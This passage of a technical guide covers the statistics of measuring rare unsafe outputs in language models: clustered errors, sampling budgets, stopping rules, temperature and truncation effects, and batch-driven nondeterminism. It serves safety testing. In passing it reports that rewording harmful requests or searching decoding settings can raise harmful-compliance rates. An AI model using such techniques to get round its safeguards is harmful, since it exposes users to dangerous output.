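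A tester who applied the rule of three to 10,000 clean samples would report an upper bound of 0.03%. With 100 prompts and the concentrated model, that bound would be wrong 90% of the time. The rule is safe if it counts prompts instead of samples. The chance that a prompt produces no hits in $k$ samples is $(1-p)^k$, which is never more than $1-p$. The chance of a clean test is therefore at most $(1-r)^m$, however the risk is spread across prompts. This gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/m$, or 3% for 100 prompts. Any tighter bound needs an assumption about how much prompts differ.

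Sampling 10,000 prompts once each measures the rate well, but it can't distinguish the two models because both give the same distribution of results. Resampling the ten or so prompts that produced hits would show the difference. If each prompt were sampled ten more times, almost all the samples would be hits for the concentrated model, and probably none would be for the uniform one.

### Clustered standard errors

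When a test repeats prompts, its standard error should come from the variation between prompts. With the same number of samples for each, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat p_i - \hat r)^2}.$$

Miller gives a general formula for clusters of unequal size and warns against pooling answers as if they were independent. Suppose a test takes 100 samples from each of 100 prompts, includes one of the concentrated model's dangerous prompts, and so measures a rate of 1%. The standard error is 0.1 percentage points under the pooled formula and 1.0 under the clustered formula.

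*evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, cites Miller for the claim that accounting for repeated sampling can more than triple the standard error. But Miller's threefold figure comes from DROP, a reading test in which many questions share one passage. Accounting for repeated sampling multiplies the standard error by the square root of the design effect, a factor that can be anything up to $\sqrt{k}$.

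Like the normal-approximation interval, clustered standard errors fail when few prompts produce hits. In the example above, they give an interval from about −1% to 3%. A safer approach is to count the prompts that produced at least one hit and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for that count. If one prompt in 100 produced a hit, the upper end is 5.4%. Only the upper end also bounds the behaviour rate, because a prompt's chance of at least one hit in 100 samples is never below its chance of a hit in one sample.

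The split between the two kinds of variance also determines how much a tester gains by giving two models the same prompts. For a paired comparison with $k$ samples per prompt from each model, Miller's formula for the number of prompts is

$$m = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_A - p_B) + \dfrac{\mathbb{E}[p_A(1-p_A)] + \mathbb{E}[p_B(1-p_B)]}{k}\right]}{(r_A - r_B)^2}.$$

Suppose the old version of a model always fails on 0.1% of prompts, and the new version always fails on those and on another 0.1%. Detecting the increase then takes about 7,800 prompts if both versions get the same ones, compared with 23,500 per version if each gets its own. If each version instead failed at the same rate on every prompt, using the same prompts for both would save nothing.

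### Choosing the number of samples per prompt

Let $c_p$ be the cost of obtaining a prompt and $c_s$ the cost of drawing and judging one sample. The test costs $m(c_p + kc_s)$. Multiplying this by the variance cancels $m$, so the best $k$ minimises

$$\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{k}\right)(c_p + kc_s).$$

Only two terms in the product depend on $k$. One grows in proportion to $k$ and the other shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and the minimum is where they are equal:

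$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_s}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}$$

Suppose an expert-written prompt costs \$5 and a judged sample costs one cent. If $\rho = 0.1$, the second ratio is 9 and $k^*$ is about 67. If $\rho = 0.5$, $k^*$ is about 22. The number of samples per prompt doesn't need to match $k^*$ exactly. With $\rho = 0.1$, doubling $k$ to 134 raises the cost of reaching a given precision by only about 5%, although taking just one sample per prompt raises it nearly eightfold.

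One sample per prompt is best for estimating an average when prompts are easy to get, for example when a developer has logs of real traffic. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), which compares models by the text they produce, derives this for the case where only the total number of responses is limited. If that total is fixed and each prompt is sampled $k$ times, the between-prompt part of the variance grows in proportion to $k$, while the within-prompt part stays the same.

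Prompts can also run out. Messing examined how to divide API calls among questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the best plan used all 200 available questions before it added wordings. A strategy that only adds questions stops improving once all of them have been used.

Evaluations of agents can also repeat only the last step of a run. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) tests agents that search for documents before answering, and compares three ways to use about 34 million tokens. One design has 446 questions, with two runs per question and one reading of the evidence collected in each run. Another has 174 questions, with two runs per question and five readings per run, and the third has 298 questions, with three runs per question and one reading per run. If all three use the same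 number of tokens, a reading takes about two-thirds as many tokens as a run, and a new question adds almost none beyond those used for its runs and readings. Repeating only the reading therefore uses fewer tokens than repeating the whole run, but not many fewer.

Testers need a large $k$ to learn about individual prompts. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a hit on each sample, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Forecasts of deployment risk also need per-prompt probabilities. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

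Rankings of models can also depend on $k$, the number of samples per prompt, if the score is the share of prompts with at least one hit. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per prompt but less safe with 1,000. Reports that use this score are therefore comparable only if they used the same $k$.

### How much wording changes the risk

Angell and colleagues rewrote each request 25 times, and their results are the best evidence here on how much $p(x)$ can differ between prompts that ask for the same thing. They estimated each probability by importance sampling, which draws from a less safe version of the model and reweights the results. The paper lists two requests for three models, with estimates for the original wording and the rewrite with the highest estimate. The last column below shows how many samples would give a 95% chance of at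 least one hit if the estimate for the original wording is right.

| Request | Model | Original | Highest rewrite | Samples to check the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning a person | Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.0015 | 600 billion |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0014 | 21 million |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | no finite number |
| Spreading prejudice | Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 | 3.2 million |
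| | Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 | 23 million |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 | 15,000 |

Angell and colleagues' brute-force runs used 10,000 samples per prompt, so counting could check only one of the six originals, the one at $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$, and at best roughly. The estimate of exactly zero most likely means none of the samples from the less safe model was harmful, in which case we can infer little from it about how small the true probability is.

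If 10,000 samples from an original request contained no unsafe responses, that would show only that its rate of unsafe responses is below 0.03%. For Llama, this would confirm that the rewrite of the request about prejudice is at least 900 times riskier than the original, whereas the estimates imply a factor of two million. For the demeaning request, it would confirm a factor of only about five, compared with an estimated 10,000.

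The high estimates are more reliable. In a check on 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled the original and the highest-scoring rewrite 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% for the originals to 61% for the rewrites with Llama, from 5% to 31% with Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% with Qwen. This compares the original with the worst of 25 versions, so the typical rewrite changes the risk less. But the results show that ordinary rewording can raise a prompt's risk from a level that 100 samples usually miss to one they usually detect.

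A test set with several wordings of each request therefore covers more of the risk than one with a single wording. But the wordings are not independently drawn requests, so the clustered standard error should treat all samples of a request, across its wordings, as one cluster.

### Spending the budget adaptively

A tester can use fewer samples by choosing which prompts to sample next as results come in. The simplest method is to sample many prompts a few times each, drop those that look safe and sample the rest more. This is reasonable for finding dangerous prompts but poor for measuring the rate of unsafe behaviour.

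Suppose a tester samples 1,000 prompts ten times each, keeps those that produce the unsafe behaviour at least once, and samples each of these 1,000 more times. Under the uniform model, about ten prompts are kept by chance, each with a probability of about 0.1%. If the tester counts the other 990 as zero, the estimated rate is 0.001%, a hundredth of the true rate. Under the concentrated model, the prompts kept are exactly the dangerous ones, and the estimate is right on average. The scheme therefore works only if risk is concentrated, as the tester assumes.

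The tester can correct this bias by keeping a random sample of the safe-looking prompts and giving them more weight. If the tester keeps one in ten of the 990, each of those counts ten times in the final average. The estimate is then unbiased, as long as it uses only the second-stage samples.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, build on the same principle. They predict how many samples a prompt can produce before the first unsafe one, using a model trained on other prompts for a rough prediction and a calibration set to correct it. With probability $\pi_i$, they give calibration prompt $i$ a full run of up to $f_i$ samples and weight its result by $1/\pi_i$. Otherwise, they draw no samples from it. They choose the probabilities to minimise the average weight within the budget. This makes $\pi_i$ proportional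 to $1/\sqrt{f_i}$, up to a maximum of 1, so prompts that need longer runs get them less often, but their results get more weight.

Davidov and colleagues set every prompt's limit before sampling starts, because changing it in response to the outputs would invalidate the guarantee. They tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B with about 30 million responses, and its bounds held for close to the intended 90% of prompts at every budget. But the guarantee covers prompts on average, so a developer cannot pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold.

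Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use the outputs so far to choose which prompt to sample next. They keep a Beta distribution for each prompt's pass rate, which for harmful requests is the chance of a refusal. They then sample the prompt they expect to most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer samples than cycling through the prompts in order. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark, it took no fewer samples at a threshold of 95%, but 54–84% fewer at thresholds of 80% or lower.

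The difference comes from how many samples it takes to confirm that a prompt is safe. With a uniform prior, 13 refusals in a row give 95% confidence that the refusal rate is above 80%. A threshold of 95% takes 58 refusals, and 99.9% takes 2,994. When the threshold is strict and nearly every prompt is safe, most of the samples have to go to confirming this, however they are allocated.

Using a separate prior for each prompt also distorts the average when the behaviour is rare. With a uniform prior, a prompt that produces no hits in 100 samples has an estimated hit probability of $1/102$, or about 1%. A test of 100 such prompts therefore gives an average rate of about 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, even though none of the 10,000 samples was a hit. Kher and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model as future work, which would use data from all the prompts to estimate each prompt's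 rate, but this seems essential for rare behaviour.

Judge calls also cost money, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of them among replies when some replies' scores are noisier than others. In a test for rare behaviour, most replies are plain refusals, so repeat judge calls are probably more useful on flagged and borderline replies.

### When to stop

Some testers sample until the estimate stabilises. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates stabilise after about 20–50 samples per prompt and proposes stopping there. That may be enough for prompts that fail often. But a prompt with a hit probability of 0.1% has a 95% chance of producing no hits in 50 samples. Its estimate would then be stable at zero, although the 95% upper confidence bound would still be 5.8%.

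Another tempting rule is to stop at the first hit and report $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples drawn. This overstates the rate. The chance that the first hit comes at sample $n$ is $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, so the average report is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

For a true rate of 0.1%, the average reported rate is 0.69%, nearly seven times too high. At 0.01%, it is more than nine times too high. Most of the excess comes from tests that get a hit early. At a true rate of 0.1%, one test in 100 gets its first hit within ten samples, giving a reported rate of at least 10%.

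Stopping at a fixed number of hits $h$, with $h$ at least 2, allows an unbiased estimate:

$$\hat p = \frac{h-1}{n-1}$$

The last sample is a hit by design, so the estimate leaves it out and uses the $h-1$ hits among the other $n-1$ samples. To check that this is unbiased, multiply the estimate by the probability of stopping at sample $n$:

$$\frac{h-1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{h-1}p^h(1-p)^{n-h} = p\binom{n-2}{h-2}p^{h-1}(1-p)^{n-h}$$

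Apart from the leading $p$, the right-hand side is the probability that the $(h-1)$th hit comes at sample $n-1$. These probabilities sum to 1 over all $n$, so the average estimate is $p$. With $h = 10$, the standard error is about 35% of the rate, however rare the behaviour is. But the expected number of samples is $10/p$, which is 100,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

A tester can cap the number of samples at $N$ without introducing bias. If the test reaches $N$ samples before the $h$th hit, the tester reports the number of hits divided by $N$, and otherwise uses the formula above. The tester has to fix both $h$ and $N$ in advance, and the binomial intervals for a fixed number of samples no longer apply exactly.

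Stopping each prompt at its first hit can cause the opposite error. Suppose a tester gives each of 10,000 prompts up to 100 samples and moves on after a hit. With the concentrated model, about ten prompts produce a hit on their first sample, while the rest use all 100 samples. Dividing total hits by total samples gives 0.001% instead of 0.1%, because the dangerous prompts contribute so few samples. The tester can instead stop each prompt at its second hit or at 100 samples, calculate the unbiased estimate for each prompt, and average these estimates with equal weight.

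## How temperature and truncation change the rate

Testers can average results over seeds because every seed gives a draw from the same distribution. They can't average over temperatures in the same way. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The seed only affects which token the program draws from the probabilities in this formula. Changing $T$ changes those probabilities, and therefore the per-prompt probability $p(x)$. Tests at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 measure different quantities, so extra samples at one temperature don't make up for having none at the other.

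### A choice between refusing and complying

Suppose the first token settles whether the model refuses or complies, and only two tokens are possible. Dividing both logits by $T$ also divides the difference between them, which raises the odds of complying to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance of complying at temperature 1. The table shows one prompt with $p_1 = 1\%$ and another with $p_1 = 60\%$. The last column gives the behaviour rate for a test set of 900 prompts like the first and 100 like the second.

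| Temperature | 1% prompt | 60% prompt | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 100% | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 2 in 10 million | 79% | 7.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 64% | 6.5% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 60% | 6.9% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 57% | 9.7% |

Lowering the temperature makes unsafe responses rarer on prompts the model usually refuses and more common on prompts it usually answers. In this test set, the overall rate of unsafe responses is highest under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding reduces the rate to zero on 900 of the 1,000 prompts.

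Temperature matters more for rarer behaviours. A one-in-a-million chance at temperature 1 becomes about one in 10,000 at 1.5 and one in 370 million at 0.7. Even lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.9 cuts the chance by a factor of 4.6.

Real replies don't follow the two-way formula exactly. If the 1% rate comes from ten compliant openings with a 0.1% chance each, it rises to 9.1% at temperature 1.5, instead of the formula's 4.5%. If complying takes two unlikely tokens in a row, each with a 10% chance, the rate rises only to 3.5%. A tester who knows only that the rate is 1% at temperature 1 can't calculate the rate at 1.5.

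Greedy decoding can also produce a behaviour other than the model's most common one, because it picks the likeliest token at each step and several tokens can lead to the same behaviour. If three refusal openings have a 20% chance each and one compliant opening has a 40% chance, greedy decoding complies every time, although 60% of samples at temperature 1 refuse.

### Truncation

Most sampling programs can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1.

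With top-p at 0.95, a refusal with a 99% chance reaches the threshold on its own, so the sampler discards the 1% alternative and the model refuses every time. A tester could draw ten million samples from this prompt, find no unsafe responses and report an upper bound of 3 in 10 million. That bound would be right for the truncated model but more than 30,000 times too low for the model without truncation.

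A higher temperature can restore a discarded branch if the program applies the temperature before truncating, as the widely used serving program vLLM does. At a temperature of 1.5, the refusal still has a 95.5% chance, so the chance of complying stays at zero. Just above 1.56, the refusal falls below 95% and the chance of complying jumps to about 5%.

Truncation works on one token at a time, so it removes a behaviour completely only if every output that shows the behaviour contains a discarded token. A model that opens with something like a refusal can still go on to comply.

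Many open models come with truncation switched on or recommended. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists the default settings for seven models used to test a method for preserving refusals at high temperatures. The last column of the table below gives the highest probability an option can have and still be removed by top-p when there are only two options.

| Model | Top-p | Top-k | Largest branch deleted |
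|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B | 0.8 | 20 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | none | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| Gemma 4 (three sizes) | 0.95 | 64 | 5% |

A tester who reports only the temperature has therefore left out a setting that can reduce a 20% chance to zero.

### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues compared greedy answers with 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for five models, giving each the same 313 harmful requests.

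| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding barely separates the last four models. It produced five harmful answers each from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three from Phi-4 and one from Olmo-3-7B. With 10,000 samples, the same four models range from 17.9% to 74.0%.

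The right-hand column counts requests with at least one hit, so very different behaviour rates could produce the same figure. Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% could reflect a behaviour rate of 0.0074%, if each of those requests produced one hit in 10,000 samples, or 74%, if every sample for those requests was a hit. The table therefore doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers more often at temperature 1 than under greedy decoding, where the rate was 1.6%. The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of samples. Taking one sample per request at temperature 1 would isolate the effect of temperature, although 313 samples would give only a rough estimate.

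The ranking of models by this count can also change as samples are added, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This can happen if one model has a few very risky prompts and the other has many slightly risky ones. Suppose model A complies half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B has a 0.1% chance of complying on half of all prompts. With one sample per prompt, A has hits on 1% of prompts and B on 0.05%. With 1,000 samples, A has hits on 2% and B on about 32%, even though A's behaviour rate is still 20 times B's.

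### Five seeds at each of four temperatures

Larsen's study compared greedy decoding with temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model gave 20 answers to each of 876 prompts from the public sets AdvBench and HarmBench, for a total of 70,080 responses. The study turned off top-p and top-k, so its results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were not obtained under those models' default settings.

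The October 2026 version of the study gives a flip rate for each temperature. This is the share of prompts whose five responses did not all get the same label from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
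| 1.0 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

About half of the average increase occurs between greedy decoding and a temperature of 0.3, and Qwen 3 hardly changes above that. The flips under greedy decoding come from rounding differences and judge inconsistency.

The flip rate measures inconsistency, so a change from refusal to partial compliance counts as much as a change to full compliance. On average over all 20 runs, 24.9% of prompts flipped. This falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as full compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. The flip rate also depends on the number of seeds. A prompt with a 1% chance of complying and a 99% chance of refusing flips in 4.9% of tests with five samples, but in 39% of tests with 50.

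A single response also matched the majority label of the five responses less often as the temperature rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Larsen found that agreement fell from 98.7% under greedy decoding to 95.1% at temperature 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With three responses instead of one, agreement was 99.7% under greedy decoding and 94.8% at 1.0. Based on these figures, Larsen recommends one sample per prompt under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

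These agreement figures are somewhat too high because the single response is one of the five that decide the majority. If the model complies with a prompt 60% of the time, each of the five responses matches their majority label 70% of the time on average, but a fresh response would match the model's usual behaviour only 60% of the time.

The recommendation is useful for finding a model's usual response to a prompt, but it works poorly for rare behaviour. If a model complies with a prompt once in 100 samples, the majority label is refusal, and the one response that disagrees with it is what the tester is looking for. The 98.7% figure also doesn't show that greedy decoding predicts what users will see at temperature 1, because it comes only from comparing greedy responses with each other.

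Five seeds are too few to measure small probabilities for individual prompts. If all five responses are refusals, the 95% upper bound on the chance of complying is still 45%. The average over prompts can be bounded more tightly because there are many prompts. If a model never complies at a given temperature, a conservative upper bound on its average compliance rate is about 0.34%. The study has a single author, and none of its models has more than 12 billion parameters. Larsen notes that larger or closed models may behave differently.

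### Why compliance was lowest at temperature 1

Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, even though responses were least consistent there. If this figure covers all four models, Larsen's other counts imply an average of about 7% at the three lower temperatures. Larsen suggests that random sampling may have produced less coherent text that failed to engage with the request, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean the model was safer.

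The study does not measure coherence, and the best outside evidence comes from higher temperatures. With top-p at 0.9, Howard and colleagues' automatic detector flagged 70.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2.0. Incoherent text can therefore badly distort a safety score, but these figures don't show that it was common at temperature 1.0.

The makeup of the prompt set may explain some of the drop. By Larsen's keyword classification, 112 of the 876 prompts were requests for copyrighted material, and the compliance rate on these was 45.9%. These prompts alone would produce a 5.9% rate over the whole set, so most of the full compliance in the study probably came from copyright requests. On prompts where a model complies more often than not, raising the temperature reduces compliance, as it did for the 60% prompt. Random sampling can also easily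 disrupt the long run of exact words needed to reproduce a known passage. A set of only requests for dangerous instructions might show the opposite trend.

People could test the incoherence explanation by reading a random sample of the temperature-1 responses to prompts that the model fully complied with under greedy decoding. If most of these responses are clear refusals, incoherence is not the reason.

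### Coherent answers at higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues ran seven models on 2,650 prompts at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with ten seeds at each temperature. They removed degenerate text before counting, which makes their results easier to interpret. Among the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, they counted those that got at least one coherent answer other than a refusal in ten samples.

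| Model | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |

The share rises with temperature for every model, and incoherent text can't be the cause. Many of these prompts were probably borderline. Qwen2.5-7B ran with top-p at 0.8, which would remove a first token that had a 1% probability. Even so, 17% of the prompts it refused under greedy decoding got a different kind of answer within ten samples at temperature 1.

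These are not rates of harmful output, because an answer that does not refuse can still be harmless, and about half of the 2,650 prompts were ones that a model should answer. The count can also only go up, because it includes only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding and leaves out those it answered greedily but refused when sampled. When Howard and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B on all 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, the share of responses that correctly refused or answered barely changed, at 83.8% for temperature 1.0, 84.3% for 1.5 and 82.4% for 2.0.

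Howard and colleagues switched Llama to p-less sampling, which adapts its cutoff to the token probabilities, because the default truncation produced so much degenerate text. This change may partly explain Llama's low share at temperature 1.0.

### Which temperature to test

If a developer serves a model at one temperature, most of the samples should be drawn at that temperature, because it determines what users receive. With 10,000 samples from one prompt and no hits, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.03%. Dividing those samples equally among four temperatures raises the bound at each to 0.12%. Pooling the four results brings the bound back to 0.03%, but it then applies to a mixture of temperatures that users may never get.

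Testing several temperatures makes sense when users can choose their own, as anyone running an open model can. According to Angell and colleagues, Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers could make models answer harmful prompts just by searching over decoding settings. For an open model, it is therefore worth reporting both the rate at the default setting and the highest rate across plausible settings. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the tester should re-estimate the rate with fresh samples at the setting that looked worst.

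High temperatures can also help testers find risky prompts with fewer samples. In the two-way example, a prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe response at temperature 1 produces one 4.5 times as often at 1.5. Testers still have to sample the prompts again at the deployed temperature to measure the rate, and the search will miss prompts that become riskier at low temperatures.

Callers of many recent commercial models can no longer choose the temperature or truncation settings. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, callers of Claude Opus 4.1 could set temperature or top-p, but not both. By October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set temperature, top-p or top-k could fail with an error. Some older models still accept these settings, and a November 2026 entry in the same notes refers to requests with non-default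 values for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't set either parameter on them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a test with reasoning off may not represent how the same model behaves with reasoning on.

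If a provider returns an error when a request sets the temperature, the tester knows that the setting had no effect. OpenRouter instead ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, so a tester could send requests at four temperatures, get similar rates and wrongly conclude that temperature makes no difference to that model. When the provider fixes the temperature, a tester can still record the model version, the date and the reasoning effort, which may help explain a later change in the measured rate.

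## Why identical requests give different outputs

A served model's replies can vary even under greedy decoding because rounding differences change the token scores slightly from one call to the next.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With ordinary 64-bit numbers,

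$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

Around $10^{20}$, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect.

Language models usually run in much coarser formats. BF16, a common choice, uses only seven of its 16 bits to store digits after the leading 1. That leaves 128 values between one power of two and the next, so values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. In that range, the spacing is about 0.016 in FP16, another 16-bit format, and about 0.000002 in 32-bit FP32.

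*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with smaller numbers. In BF16, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, because the sum is rounded down, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

Rounding can also magnify a tiny difference. In BF16, a score of 20.0624 rounds to 20, while 20.0626 rounds to 20.125. A gap of 0.125 between two scores makes one token 13% more likely than the other, which is enough to change which token ranks first when the two are close. In another of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a ratio of 1.133, which is what a single BF16 step of 0.125 produces. In a second run of the same prompt, the two words were almost tied at 46.6%, with "have" just ahead, so greedy decoding chose "have"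 instead of "know".

### How other people's requests change a reply

A model's scores come from many long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) computes them with small programs called kernels, which spread the work over many cores. When the server is processing many requests, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums to compute. With few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and then add the partial results. For example, a kernel might add 1,000 terms in one sequence on a busy server and in four blocks of 250 on a quiet one, and the two groupings round differently.

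Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang process all active requests together in one batch, so the number of other users affects how the kernels group the numbers they add. The grouping affects rounding, but no text passes from one request to another. The grouping can also change when the server reuses stored work from an earlier prompt. A tester who sends the same request twice may therefore get different outputs even if nobody else is using the server.

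Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of load alone in *Detent*. They gave two models the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, under greedy decoding at three levels of load. With SGLang's standard settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33. Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on only 16.

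Most rounding differences have no visible effect because the most likely token is usually well ahead of the next. But a single changed token can redirect the rest of the reply. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server receiving six requests per second. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched right after it. Longer replies are more likely to diverge. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, 39% of 500-token replies would diverge, as would nearly all 10,000-token replies.

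For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a widely cited September 2025 post by Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. The first difference was in Feynman's birthplace, which 992 replies gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

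### Parallel threads or batch size

Many people attribute this variation to parallel computing. A GPU runs many threads at once, and if each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on chance timing. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, said that he and many others had believed it until they read the lab's post.

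Thinking Machines Lab agrees that rounding is the underlying problem but doesn't think random timing is why the order changes. Some kernels do depend on timing, but the lab says that language models don't normally use them to generate text, and Gond and colleagues agree. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. When it multiplied one row alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed. This lack of batch invariance makes outputs seem random, because batch size varies with server load, which users can neither see nor control.

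When the lab replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 replies about Feynman became identical, although the new kernels still ran on many parallel threads. This is the best evidence for the lab's account, because some replies should still have differed if random timing had contributed much. That test used one prompt and one model, but Xin and colleagues also tested batch-invariant kernels on two models spread over four GPUs. The computed values stayed the same in every case they tried, including when a request had different neighbours or a different position in the batch.

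Yuan and colleagues compared different hardware and batch sizes, which would change how sums are grouped under either account, so their experiments can't settle the question.

The cause affects whether private tests can reveal the variation. If random timing were responsible, a tester could see the variation by repeating a request on a private machine. If batch size is responsible, a private server that gets the same requests in the same batches will give the same replies every time, and the tester could wrongly conclude that users of the public service also get consistent replies.

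### Changing the hardware and the number format

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They tested each combination in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table shows their results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The accuracy columns give the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, over the 12 combinations. The length columns give the standard deviation of reply length, in tokens, averaged over problems.

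| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

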